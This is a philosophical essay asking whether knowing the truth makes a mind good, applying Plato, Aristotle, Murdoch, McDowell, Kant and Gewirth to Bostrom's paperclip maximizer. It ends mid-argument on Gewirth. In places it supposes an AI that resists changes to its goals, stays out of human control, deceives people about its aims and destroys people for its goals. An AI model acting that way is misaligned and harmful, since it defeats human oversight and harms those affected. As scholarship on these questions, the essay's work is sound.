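# Does knowing the truth make a mind good? Philosophical arguments and their application to artificial minds

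## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Whether knowledge makes a mind good is one of the oldest questions in moral philosophy. Socrates, as Plato portrays him, held that nobody who really knows what is good does wrong. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that reason shows people how things are and how to get what they want, but does not determine what they want. Immanuel Kant, a generation later, disagreed, arguing that reason by itself binds whoever has it to morality. The dispute was long about human beings, and occasionally God. It now extends to artificial minds, which might come to know far more than any person without sharing a person's biology or upbringing.

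In the standard example, from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a machine that far outperforms the best human minds and whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change that goal, and it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Suppose, going a little beyond Bostrom's text, that this machine has also learned nearly everything. It takes cities apart for their metal even though it can predict how much each person in them will suffer.

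Is anything wrong with the paperclip maximizer, considered as a mind? It may know almost everything except that suffering matters more than paperclips, and it would stop if it learned this. Or it may know this too but lack a motive to act on it, so that it could write a flawless case against its own behaviour and still continue. Or it may be missing nothing, and the horror is only a reaction of the people watching. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could do ethics better than human thinkers, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence, and also that its designers would have to choose its original motives. On his account, if anything is missing, it is the motive.

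### What it means to have the truth

"Knowing the truth" can refer to several relations between a mind and the world, and a claim that holds for one may not hold for the others.

The simplest sense of knowing the truth is holding true beliefs. Someone who has memorised an almanac holds thousands of them but may have no idea why any of them is true. Reasoning well is a skill, and it can lead to false beliefs, as when a careful detective relies on forged documents and identifies the wrong suspect. Wanting the truth for its own sake is a motive, like that of a mathematician who stays up all night over a problem with no practical use. Mystics and some metaphysicians also claim insight into what is fundamentally real, such as how shallow the boundary is between oneself and others, which a person could lack despite knowing the whole almanac.

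Rationality can be epistemic or instrumental. Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs in line with the evidence and good reasoning. A juror shows it when she becomes less sure of a defendant's guilt because his alibi checks out. Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing effective means to whatever goals one has. A burglar shows it when he learns the guard's rounds before he picks the lock. Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" in *The Superintelligent Will* to mean something close to instrumental rationality, a general skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Some philosophers use "rational" more broadly, so that a person with monstrous aims counts as irrational however well he plans. Much confusion comes from switching between the broader and narrower uses.

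The two skills overlap, since a planner with badly wrong beliefs will make bad plans, but a mind can be much better at one than the other. A mind with inconsistent probabilities is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. Bostrom points out that a mind that never expects to be offered such bets loses little by leaving the inconsistency alone, and saves some effort. In the simplest formal models, a fact that could never change any of an agent's decisions has no value to that agent, unless the agent values knowledge for its own sake. Bostrom gives the humorous example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. A machine could therefore be excellent at achieving its goals and have no interest in most of what is true.

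A final goal is something a mind pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives the example of the paperclip machine, which might set itself the goal of mining a great deal of ore, but only because ore can be made into paperclips. If it learned of a better source of metal, it would stop mining. A discovery of that kind would not make it give up paperclips, because it doesn't make them as a means to anything else.

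A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in almost every domain. An example would be a single system that outdid the best chemists, negotiators and novelists at their own work, and most other people at theirs. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was not a superintelligence, because it could only play chess. Bostrom also excludes corporations and the scientific community because he considers them too loosely joined to count as single intellects. His 2003 definition lists "general wisdom" among the fields in which a superintelligence excels. If wisdom includes caring about the right things, then a superintelligence is good by definition, so the question stays open only if "wisdom" refers to cognitive performance.

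### Judgements, motives and conduct

"Values" is just as ambiguous. It may refer to someone's moral judgements (what she thinks is right or wrong), her motives, or her actions.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *moral judgment and motivation* has an ordinary example of how someone can judge correctly, feel motivated to act on that judgement, and still act badly. A friend asks me for a lift to the airport. I believe I should agree, and I feel some pull to do so, but I lie and tell her I have other plans.

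The separation between judgement and motive matters more with machines, because their judgements are much easier to see than their motives. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports a small test that asked a language model whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. The model refused at once and gave the right moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model can produce a correct moral judgement, but much weaker evidence about its motives, since a system with bad goals may, according to the same paper, have incentives to deceive people about them.

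A mind can also behave well without being good. A paperclip machine that still needed human miners might treat them very well. Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It cooperates as long as cooperation yields more digits, and stops once it expects to get more by destroying the human species. People who hope that a knowledgeable mind will be good presumably want it to act well because it is moved by what matters, and to keep doing so when acting well no longer serves its other goals.

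### The four links from knowledge to good conduct

An argument that starts from what a mind knows and ends with how it acts has a fair distance to cover. It needs four claims:

1. Truth. There are truths about what matters.
2. Discovery. A good enough mind comes to know them.
3. Motive. Knowing them gives that mind a motive to act on them.
4. Strength. That motive prevails over the mind's other motives.

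The claim about truth usually comes from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. In the example that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), a realist about promises takes "Nigel has an obligation to keep his promise" to report a fact, much as "Nyx is a black cat" does, and to be true if things are as reported. Not all realists go so far as to say that moral truth is independent of what anyone thinks or wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* distinguishes minimal realism, on which moral claims are attempts to state facts and some succeed, from robust realism, which adds that those facts are objective. The addition matters for a machine. If moral truths held only because of commitments that human beings share, a mind without those commitments could learn all about them, as an anthropologist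 learns the customs of an island, and find that none of them applied to it.

Each link can fail while the others hold, and the paperclip machine shows how.

Take away truth, and there is nothing about what matters for the machine to have overlooked. Its knowledge may be complete.

Suppose instead that there are such truths but the machine never learns them. It may lack whatever faculty a mind needs to grasp them, a possibility Bostrom raises. Or it may never investigate them. It would have good reason to study what people believe about right and wrong, because those beliefs predict when people will try to switch it off, but whether the beliefs are true makes no difference to paperclip production.

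An amoralist is someone who can correctly say what is right but is not moved by it. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung allows that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at answering moral questions and writing ethics papers, yet have no motive to act on their conclusions. Moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motive to do it, would rule this out, at least for minds that make sincere moral judgements.

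Even then the motive may be outweighed, as it was with the lift to the airport. The machine might want to spare the city but want the metal a million times more. This possibility is enough for Bostrom's argument. He says that even if some beliefs can motivate an agent on their own, the agent may have standing desires strong enough to override them. He also suggests that someone could build a highly intelligent system so alien that it had no clear counterpart to human beliefs and desires. An argument that knowing leads to wanting might not apply to such a system.

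Published versions of the chain often omit a link or two. Dung reports an argument by Olle Häggström that a superintelligence is necessarily moral, given moral realism, internalism and the claim that moral truths are knowable. Those premises cover truth, discovery and motive but not strength. Dung observes that on many internalist views moral motivation is defeasible, meaning that other motives can override it. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues more briefly that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will align with the objective values, whether or not its designers want that. The paper concedes that how anyone discovers such values is an open question. Its argument assumes motive and strength in the phrase "genuine moral agent". Someone who doubts that the paperclip machine would care about moral truth will doubt, for the same reason, that it is a genuine moral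 agent, so the phrase gives her no reason to change her mind.

The conclusion needs all four links, so it is less certain than any one of them. Someone who gives each link an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). None of the links is a fringe view. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, though this supports only one of the four links.

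If the chain is broken, we cannot infer a mind's goodness from its knowledge. The mind may still act well because of how somebody raised or built it.

### Two routes that bypass the chain

Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion without going link by link.

One argument, which descends from Kant, starts from the nature of reasoning. On this view, simply being an agent, with a consistent policy for acting, commits a mind to moral norms, whether or not it discovers moral facts in the world and is moved by them. If this is right, a paperclip machine that reasons about what to do is inconsistent. Petersen calls the claim highly controversial and repeats Allan Gibbard's objection that a perfectly coherent Caligula, who seeks to maximise suffering in the world, seems possible. A post on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) points out that any Kantian convergence would apply only to rational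 agents with conscious goals, plans and values, and a short-sighted machine might manipulate its surroundings extremely efficiently without being such an agent.

The other route starts from the love of truth. It assumes a mind that already wants the truth for its own sake, so its defenders don't have to show that knowledge creates a motive. They claim that this love of truth brings other good traits with it, such as honesty and a willingness to accept correction from other minds. The route does not obviously require moral realism. It does not apply to the paperclip machine, which seeks truths only as a means to make paperclips. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine is a harder case, because it does pursue truths, the digits of pi, and would sacrifice everyone to calculate the next digit. Defenders of this route have to explain why that pursuit is not the love of truth they mean.

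### Which minds the claim is about

"A mind that knows enough will be good" can be a claim about every possible mind, most minds that people are likely to build, or one particular system. These claims need very different evidence.

A single counterexample would refute the claim that knowing the truth makes every possible mind good. The paperclip machine therefore only has to be possible, even if it is unlikely or impractical. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, is a claim about possibility in the same sense. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not address how easy a given combination would be to build.

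Several critics of the paperclip story argue only that it is unlikely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls such scenarios highly unrealistic, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence comes with values built in. Even if this is right, the paperclip machine could still be possible. The argument also doesn't show that the built-in values are morally good, since what helps an organism flourish may be bad for its neighbours. Peter Railton, as Dung reads him, argues that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other, so that a superintelligence would acquire moral abilities by default, though he does not claim that it must.

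Bostrom and Petersen disagree about which goals would be easy to build into a superintelligence. Bostrom thinks it would probably be technically easier to make one that cares only about the digits of pi than one with humanlike values. Petersen replies that even "maximise paperclips" is far too vague to program in advance, since it leaves open whether staples count, or whether a paperclip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or there is no paper left for it to clip. He concludes that a superintelligence would have to work out its final goals by reasoning about them, that ethics could enter into this reasoning, and that an ethical superintelligence is therefore more likely than Bostrom thinks.

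Counting possible goals will not settle this. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) discusses what agents with "most possible final goals" would tend to do, but most possible goals are ones that no company would ever train a system to have. The minds people build will have goals from a small and unrepresentative set, which could make them better or worse than most possible minds.

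The general arguments support only limited conclusions about any particular mind. The same paper takes the orthogonality thesis to mean, roughly, that training a very intelligent system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Such training does not rule that goal out either. To find out whether a given system has it, people would have to look at how its makers trained it and how it behaves, including when it has nothing to gain from behaving well.

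## Socrates and Plato on knowing the good and doing it

Socrates left no writings. His claim that nobody does wrong knowingly survives mainly in the dialogues of his student Plato. Socrates is usually the main speaker in them, and scholars still argue about how much of what he says is his own and how much is Plato's.

In Plato's *Protagoras* (1924 translation), Socrates says most people think a man can have knowledge and still be governed by anger, pleasure, love or fear, which drag his knowledge about like a slave. Socrates disagrees, and so does Protagoras, a celebrated teacher who charges for lessons in virtue. They hold that someone who has learned what is good and what is bad will always act on that knowledge. Their view covers the last two links in the chain from knowledge to conduct, because it implies that knowing the good motivates a person to do it and that no other motive is ever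 stronger.

### Why nobody wants what is bad for them

The shortest version of the argument is in Plato's *Meno* (1924 translation). Meno, a young aristocrat, proposes that virtue is desiring honourable things and being able to get them. Socrates asks whether anyone desires bad things. Meno thinks that some people desire them because they mistake them for good things, and that others desire them knowing they are bad.

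Socrates argues that people who want bad things because they mistake them for good ones actually want good things. A man who drinks poison because he thinks it is medicine wants medicine. Socrates then asks whether people who supposedly want what they know to be bad also know that it will harm them, and Meno says they must. Socrates replies that people are miserable to the extent that they suffer harm, and nobody wants to be miserable, so nobody knowingly wants bad things. He concludes that the desire for good things "belongs to our common nature" and that no one is better than anyone else in that respect.

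So far this is about harm to oneself. An embezzler knows that the theft is bad for the pensioners, but he thinks it is rather good for him. To reach wrongdoing, the argument needs another premise:

1. Everyone wants what is good for them, and does what seems best for them at the time.
2. Wrongdoing harms the person who does it.
3. So the wrongdoer gets something he does not want.
4. He would not have chosen it if he had known this, so he acted in error.

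Socrates defends the second premise in another dialogue, the *Gorgias*, where he compares injustice in the soul to disease in the body. I doubt many readers find the premise obvious. An embezzler who is never caught and enjoys a long retirement on the money doesn't seem to have been harmed by his crime. Socrates has to say that the crime damaged the man's soul, that this matters more than his mood, and that the man hasn't noticed the damage.

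The first premise, "Everyone wants the good", could mean that people want whatever really is good, or that they want whatever they believe is good. Chafets, in a University of Chicago dissertation on the *Gorgias* and the *Republic*, argues that Socrates holds a version of both. On this reading, all desire is for what is really good, whether or not the person knows what that is, and whenever people act, they believe that what they are doing is good. The embezzler took the money because he believed that doing so was good. Since he wants what is really good, he would have a reason of his own to stop if he learned that he was wrong.

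### The art of measurement

The *Protagoras* has a longer argument, aimed at people who say they did something bad, knowing it was bad, because pleasure overcame them. Socrates asks why they call a pleasure bad. Their reason is that it later leads to disease or poverty, which are painful. Surgery, hard training and military service are painful now, but people call them good because they lead to health, safety or wealth. Socrates' opponents can't name any standard except pleasure and pain, so he treats "pleasant" and "good" as two names for the same thing and substitutes one for the other. Their explanation then becomes that the man did what was bad, knowing it was bad, because the good overcame him. Socrates imagines a rude questioner laughing at this. The only sense he can make of it is that the man accepted a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good.

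Socrates explains why people make such a bad trade by saying that things look bigger when they are near. Plato gives no figures, but suppose an evening's wine brings 10 units of pleasure and the next day's hangover brings 30 units of pain. Suppose also that the apparent size of each is its real size divided by the number of hours away it is, much as a tree looks smaller further down the road.

| Time of judging | Wine (really 10) | Hangover (really 30) | Which looks bigger |
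|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in the morning | 13 hours away, looks like 0.8 | 24 hours away, looks like 1.25 | Hangover |
| 8 in the evening | 1 hour away, looks like 10 | 12 hours away, looks like 2.5 | Wine |

In the morning the man resolves to stay sober, and in the evening he drinks, though only the distances in time have changed. Someone with the art of measurement would correct for distance, get 10 against 30 both times, and not drink. Socrates says that appearances make people change their minds back and forth like this, while measurement would let the soul rest in the truth. Measurement is a kind of knowledge, so Plato has Socrates conclude that what people call being overcome by pleasure is really ignorance.

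The argument relies on the claim that it is not in human nature to pursue what one thinks bad instead of the good. Socrates states this claim outright only after he has finished discussing measurement. Without it, the drinker could correctly calculate that he would lose 20 units overall and pour the wine anyway. Most people think they have seen this happen, often in themselves. Swapping the words makes their account sound silly, but there is no contradiction in saying that a man knew a good was smaller and took it because it was close.

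The comparison with eyesight is also inconclusive. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. But she will bet that they are equal, so the appearance no longer controls what she does. For Socrates to be right, desire must follow the measurement, as her bet does. His opponents think that desire, like the look of the lines, sometimes stays the same whatever one has learned.

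He must also assume that wine and health can be measured on a single scale of pleasure. If the wine offered something that no amount of health could replace, the drinker could know that sobriety was better overall and still miss what he was giving up, so he could still be tempted.

The argument so far concerns only prudence, and a mind that measured its own pleasures and pains perfectly might still be a successful crook. To extend the argument to virtue, Socrates has his companions agree that honourable actions are good and therefore pleasant, and he applies this to courage. Going to war is honourable, so it must be better and more pleasant than staying at home. Cowards stay at home, so they must be ignorant of what is really dreadful. Protagoras nods reluctantly at this and then stops answering. His reluctance is reasonable, because a soldier who dies in the first hour of a just battle has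 hardly chosen the more pleasant course. Without the premise that honourable actions are pleasant, the art of measurement only explains how to manage one's own pleasures and pains.

### The Form of the Good

In Plato's *Republic* (1930 translation), Socrates no longer measures the good by pleasure. He points out that people who say the good is pleasure have to admit that some pleasures are bad, so they end up calling the same things both good and bad. Others say the good is knowledge, but when asked what it is knowledge of, they can only answer "the good".

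Socrates turns to the Form of the Good. For Plato, a Form is the single reality behind the many things that share a name, such as beauty itself as opposed to beautiful faces and songs. People can grasp it in thought but can't see it. Just actions and everything else become beneficial through their relation to the Good, and a person who knew everything except the Good would gain nothing from that knowledge. Socrates admits that he has no adequate knowledge of the Good, and he compares it to the sun. The sun lets eyes see and makes things visible, and the Good is similarly the source of truth and reason.

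The drinker in the *Protagoras* knew what he wanted but misjudged the amounts of pleasure and pain. In the *Republic*, people can also be wrong about what is worth wanting. Socrates says that many people would settle for seeming just, but nobody settles for things that only seem good. He still thinks that every soul pursues what is really good and does everything for its sake, without being able to say what it is.

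Intelligence alone doesn't lead to knowledge of the good. In Plato's cave, prisoners chained since childhood take the shadows on a wall for reality and give prizes to whoever best guesses which shadow will come next. One of them reaches daylight only because someone frees him, turns him round and drags him up a steep path. Education, on this picture, turns the whole soul so that the sight it already has points in the right direction, rather than putting sight into blind eyes. Socrates mentions people reputed to be bad but clever, who quickly see whatever interests them and do more harm the sharper their sight is. A machine that could predict every shadow would still know nothing of what lies outside the cave.

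Plato thinks that most knowledge does not make people good, although he is often cited for the view that it does. He makes an exception for knowledge of the Good, which a person can reach only if his desires have already turned towards it. Even here he isn't confident of the details. Socrates introduces his account of the Good as the way things appear to him, and says that God knows whether it is true. He adds that people who have reached this knowledge are unwilling to concern themselves with human affairs, so he does not think that seeing the Good makes people eager to help others.

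### The stream of desire

Plato's other addition is about the strength of motives. In the *Protagoras*, desire follows judgement. The *Republic* divides the soul into reason, spirit and appetite, so appetite can pull against reason, and Plato has to explain why appetite loses.

Plato has Socrates explain that when a man's desires incline strongly towards one thing, they grow weaker for others, like a stream diverted into another channel. If they flow towards learning, he will care little for bodily pleasures or the money that buys them, so he will be temperate. Because he is used to contemplating all time and all existence, he can't think human life very important, so he won't fear death. A man who is orderly and neither greedy nor cowardly could hardly be unjust.

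This is plausible psychology up to a point, since people absorbed in their work do forget to eat. But a strong desire to learn only weakens the motives that compete with it, and it can supply motives for wrongdoing too. A scientist who would never steal money might steal a rival's data. The thought that human life is no great matter is also a strange foundation for justice, because although it may help the philosopher face his own death calmly, it could just as well make him careless about other people's deaths.

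Adeimantus, Plato's brother, objects in the dialogue that the facts are against Socrates. He says that most people who stay with philosophy too long become cranks, or even rascals, and that the best of them become useless. Socrates agrees. He blames the uselessness on the cities, which treat philosophers as an ignorant crew would treat a real navigator. He later blames the rascals on bad upbringing, which he thinks does the most damage to the most gifted natures. This is a serious concession, because it means the same talent can produce a philosopher or an unusually dangerous criminal, depending on upbringing.

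### Aristotle on acting against one's own judgement

Akrasia, which English translators call weakness of will or lack of self-control, is acting against one's own judgement of what is best. In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that Socrates' denial that akrasia happens plainly contradicts the observed facts. He argues that before the craving arrives, the akratic person doesn't think he should give in to it.

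Some of Socrates' defenders had compromised by saying that people never act against knowledge but do act against opinion, which is weaker. Aristotle replies that some people are as sure of their opinions as others are of what they know, so the distinction doesn't help. His own solution separates having knowledge from using it. Someone who has learned geometry still knows it in a sense while asleep, and Aristotle thinks strong passions put people into a condition like sleep, madness or drunkenness.

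A man may believe that he should avoid sweets, but also that sweet things are pleasant and that the thing in front of him is sweet. His appetite leads him to act on the thought of pleasure rather than the prohibition, so he eats it. He may even say "I shouldn't be doing this" while eating. Aristotle thinks this is weak evidence of knowledge, because drunks can recite the philosopher Empedocles' verses and beginners can string together phrases from a subject they don't yet understand. To know something properly, a person has to make it part of himself, which takes time.

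Aristotle ends up closer to Socrates than he started. He grants that passion never overpowers a person's general knowledge, only their grasp of the particular case. This fits a man who loses his temper better than it fits a smoker who lights up while calmly thinking that this very cigarette is bad for her and that she ought to put it out. Aristotle would have to say that she is less clear-headed than she seems, and he has no independent evidence for that.

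A machine without bodily appetites might never suffer from akrasia, but that wouldn't make it good. Aristotle contrasts the akratic person with the self-indulgent one, who pursues every pleasure because he thinks he should. The self-indulgent person has no inner conflict, but Aristotle considers the akratic person better because the best thing in him, his principle, survives. The paperclip maximizer resembles the self-indulgent person in that it acts on its principles without hesitation.

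Aristotle's larger disagreement with Socrates is about how anyone comes to know what is good. In Book 6, he describes cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set, which is close to what Bostrom means by intelligence. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and the right goal. Only a good person can see what the right goal is, because wickedness makes people mistaken about the starting points of action, so nobody can be practically wise without being good. Aristotle concludes that Socrates was right that nobody can have the virtues in the full sense without practical wisdom, but wrong that the virtues are forms of knowledge.

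Aristotle thinks people acquire the right goals mainly through practice. He says that most intellectual virtue comes from instruction, but moral virtue comes from habit. In Book 10, he doubts that argument can reform a person who lives by his passions and has never tasted what is noble. Habit must first prepare the student's soul to enjoy and hate the right things, as a farmer prepares soil for seed. So "the wise are good" is true, but it doesn't help us predict how a clever stranger will behave, because we would have to find out whether he was good before calling him wise.

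### Murdoch and McDowell on seeing what matters

Two philosophers who taught at Oxford in the twentieth century revived the idea that goodness is a kind of knowledge, and both thought of that knowledge as something like sight.

Iris Murdoch, in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), describes a mother who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law unpolished, noisy and tiresomely childish, but treats her beautifully and lets none of this show. Suspecting that she is snobbish and jealous, the mother decides to look again, and gradually comes to see the young woman as spontaneous, cheerful and youthful. The mother's outward behaviour doesn't change. Murdoch even lets us suppose that the daughter-in-law has emigrated or died, so that there is no behaviour left to change. Murdoch still thinks the mother has done something morally important. She calls it attention, a term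 she borrows from the French philosopher Simone Weil, and means by it a just and loving look at an individual person.

This resembles the art of measurement, except that the source of distortion is the ego rather than nearness in time. People's jealousy and vanity distort how they see everything else. Correcting that distortion is most of what it takes to act well, since on Murdoch's view the way people have been looking at things has usually settled most of their choice before the moment of choosing arrives. But a loving look can distort too, as it does when a bully's parents look at their child. Murdoch grants that a change of view like the mother's could sometimes be self-deception, so love can't be the only test of whether someone sees accurately.

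John McDowell defends Socrates more directly. In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), he argues that a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, and that this sensitivity is knowledge. He thinks nobody could write it down as a set of rules, because there will always be cases where applying the rules mechanically would be unkind. Aristotle had compared grasping particular cases to seeing that a figure is a triangle, and said that experience gives older people an eye for what to do.

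McDowell's most distinctive claim is that a virtuous person's perception of what a situation requires "silences" competing reasons instead of outweighing them. Suppose a woman on her way to a concert comes across an injured cyclist. If she is merely self-controlled, she weighs the concert against the cyclist's needs, decides the cyclist matters more, and stays with some reluctance. If she is virtuous, she may still like music, but in this situation the concert gives her no reason to leave, so she has nothing to weigh.

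If McDowell is right, the link of strength holds for anyone who sees the situation fully, because no rival reason is left that could be stronger. He can also explain akrasia much as Aristotle does, by saying that desire clouds the akratic person's view. But suppose the woman describes the cyclist's injuries perfectly, agrees that she ought to stay, and goes to the concert. McDowell will say that she didn't see the situation as a virtuous person sees it. Unless we can check this by something other than whether she stays, no case could count against him. Silencing is also hard to believe when the sacrifice is large. A person who gives up her life for others surely gives up something that counted, even if she was right to do it.

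### A mind with no good of its own

Socrates says that the desire for one's own good is part of human nature, but he doesn't say that every possible mind has it. His argument that people who know the good will do it depends on this desire. A paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, could lack the desire and so know what is good without pursuing it.

Suppose some things are good or bad for the machine, perhaps because it is conscious and can suffer, but it doesn't seek what is good for it. It would melt itself down if that produced more paperclips. Then the first premise, that everyone wants what is good for them, is false of the machine. Even if Socrates could prove that destroying cities damages its soul, the proof would give it no motive to stop.

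Now suppose the machine has no good of its own, like a thermostat. Then nothing can harm it, so the second premise, that wrongdoing harms the wrongdoer, fails. A defender of Socrates could reply that the machine's good is getting what it wants. That rescues the first premise but not the second, because a machine that turns a city into paperclips gets exactly what it wants. The art of measurement would help it do so. If it were inclined to take a thousand paperclips today and lose a million next year, better measurement would lead it to wait.

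A Platonist might instead claim that every mind pursues the good, and that this one has mistaken paperclips for it. This would make sense for a machine whose designers had told it to find out what is good and do that, and whose first guess was paperclips. Such a machine would change course when it discovered its mistake, just as the man with the poison would put down the cup. But the maximizer can pursue paperclips without ever having thought that they are good, so it has no belief about the good to correct.

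Murdoch would say that the machine has never attended to the people in the city. It knows how much each of them will suffer, but only as a fact about the obstacles around its metal. She explains people's failure to see each other by their vanity, fear and jealousy, but this explanation doesn't carry over to the machine, which may have none of these. It could be selfless and still not care. If attention means accuracy without the distortions of the ego, the machine may already have it. If attention has to be loving, the machine lacks a motive as well as information.

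McDowell would say that the machine fails to see a person's suffering as a reason to stop. It might learn to predict, in every new case, what kind people would call cruel. On his view it would still lack what a kind person knows, because she sees an action's cruelty as ruling the action out. The machine could therefore know everything that a prediction can test and still be ignorant in McDowell's sense. Whether any human is like this is partly a question for the psychology of amoralists. McDowell, following Aristotle, thinks that people come to see reasons of this kind through upbringing, and he doesn't claim that an argument could persuade someone who started with none of the right concerns.

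## Kantian arguments that reasoning binds a mind to morality

Socrates's argument relies on a desire for one's own good, which a machine might lack. Kant thought that no desire could explain why morality binds everyone, because for any desire, someone might not have it. In the preface to the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he says that the command not to lie applies to all rational beings, not just humans. He meant this fairly literally, and as a young man he had speculated in print about the inhabitants of other planets. Whatever makes morality binding must therefore be something all rational beings share, and Kant thought that only reason fits.

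### The moral law and the false promise

Kant calls "If you want to be rich, save money" a hypothetical imperative. It applies only to people who want to be rich, and they can escape it by giving up that goal. A categorical imperative applies to people whatever they want. Hume would have accepted that reason can produce hypothetical imperatives at most.

To explain how reason could command anything without a goal behind it, Kant starts from how rational beings act. A stone falls according to laws, but a rational being can act on its idea of a law, that is, on a principle. A person's maxim, in Kant's terms, is the principle she acts on. If we set aside everything in a maxim that depends on what she happens to want, he says, only the form of a law remains, something that could hold for everyone. So he arrives at the test of universal law, which requires acting only on a maxim that you can at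 the same time will to be a universal law.

His best-known example is a false promise:

1. A man needs money. He knows he can never repay a loan, and that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay.
2. His maxim is that whenever he needs money, he will borrow it and promise to pay it back, though he knows he won't.
3. He imagines a world in which everyone in need acts on this maxim, as reliably as if it were a law of nature.
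4. In that world nobody believes such promises, and lenders laugh at them.
5. So he can't will that everyone act on his maxim and also that he get his money by it.

Kant objects that a man's false promise works only if he is an exception. This objection doesn't depend on false promises having bad effects. Some maxims fail in another way. Kant admits that a world where nobody helped anyone could exist, but he thinks nobody could will it, since anyone may need help some day.

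If the paperclip maximizer buys ore on credit that it never means to repay, it fails the test, just as the man does. But suppose it takes the city apart on the maxim "turn whatever contains metal into paperclips". A world in which every agent did that would serve the machine's goal very well. A Kantian can describe the maxim more broadly, as "destroy whoever stands in the way of my goal", and point out that the machine couldn't will that others treat it this way. Whether the machine fails the test then depends on how its maxim is described, and Kant gives no clear rule for choosing a description. His argument for helping others is weaker still against a superintelligence, which might be right to expect that it will never need help.

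The machine could also ask why it has to be able to will its maxim for everyone. A Kantian may answer that reasons are general, so anything that gives the machine a reason to act would give the same reason to anyone in its position. The machine can accept this without wanting others to act on that reason, just as a chess player can accept that her opponent has an excellent reason to take her queen without wanting him to take it.

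Kant thought that a mind can be bound by the moral law and still disobey it. A perfectly rational will, such as God's, would act morally without needing commands. Human beings have inclinations as well as reason, so they often fail to do what they know they ought to do. A machine that reasoned well but had a strong drive to make paperclips might fail in the same way.

Kant also had trouble proving that the law binds every rational being. In the last part of the *Groundwork*, he argues that a rational being has to think of itself as free when it decides what to do, and that a free will is a will under moral laws. Three years later, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he treats our awareness of the moral law as a "fact of reason" that he can't derive from anything more basic. In a footnote in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he concedes that the most rational being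 in the world might still need its inclinations to move it, and might reason about them superbly without ever suspecting that there is a moral law. This is close to a description of the paperclip maximizer. The law binds beings with what Kant calls pure practical reason, and a machine's skill at finding ore for paperclips doesn't show that it has any.

### If Kant is right about superintelligence

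The philosopher David Chalmers asks in *The Singularity* (2010) what Kant's view would mean for an intelligence explosion, in which machines design more capable machines, which design still more capable ones. If Hume is right, the character of the last machine depends on the values people give the first and how well those values survive. If Kant is right that some values are more rational than others, and intelligence brings rationality, then a sufficiently intelligent machine might reject its predecessors' values as irrational.

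Chalmers says this would make it harder for people to fix the values of later machines, but those machines might have better values than the ones people chose. Kant held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If he was right, Chalmers says, an intelligence explosion would lead to a "morality explosion", and the resulting machines would presumably be benign.

Chalmers leans towards Hume, though he isn't certain, and he argues that the inference from intelligence to morality could fail in several places. A mind might be intelligent without being rational. Kant's notion of rationality may already include morality, in which case a machine could grow more intelligent indefinitely without growing more rational in his sense. Even if intelligence does affect values, it may not improve them. Perhaps more intelligent minds get bored with simple goals and adopt complex ones that are no more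 moral.

Chalmers is just as cautious about the opposite assumption, common to most discussions of AI, that a machine's goals are separate from its reasoning about facts and means. He thinks machines with this separation are certainly possible, at least as limited systems, but it isn't obvious to him that every AI would work this way, or that people do.

### Gewirth's argument from agency

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to do what Kant had found so difficult. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he starts from claims that have no moral content and that he thinks every agent has to accept. The argument is in the first person, because Gewirth says only that each agent must accept the steps from its own point of view:

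1. I act for some purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good, at least in the sense that I think it worth pursuing.
3. I can't pursue any purpose at all without freedom and well-being.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must hold that I have a right to them, which means that other agents ought not to interfere with them.
6. My ground for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes. Every other agent has the same ground, so I must grant every agent the same right.

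Gewirth calls the result the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of those they affect as well as their own. Freedom includes the long-term ability to act by choice, which prison and slavery take away. If the argument works, an agent that rejects the principle contradicts itself, whatever its goals.

The opening steps of Gewirth's argument fit a paperclip maximizer surprisingly well. It has a purpose, and to pursue that purpose it must keep working and stay out of anyone's control. In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, the computational linguist András Kornai (2014) observes that freedom and well-being, in Gewirth's sense, are among the instrumental goals that Bostrom expects intelligent machines to have. Instrumental goals are things that are useful for almost any final goal.

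The first problem is the move from step 4 to step 5, where "I need this" becomes "I have a right to this". Gewirth defends the move by arguing that if I deny the right, I accept that other agents may take my freedom away. That seems to contradict my earlier claim that I must have my freedom, because it allows that I may be left without it.

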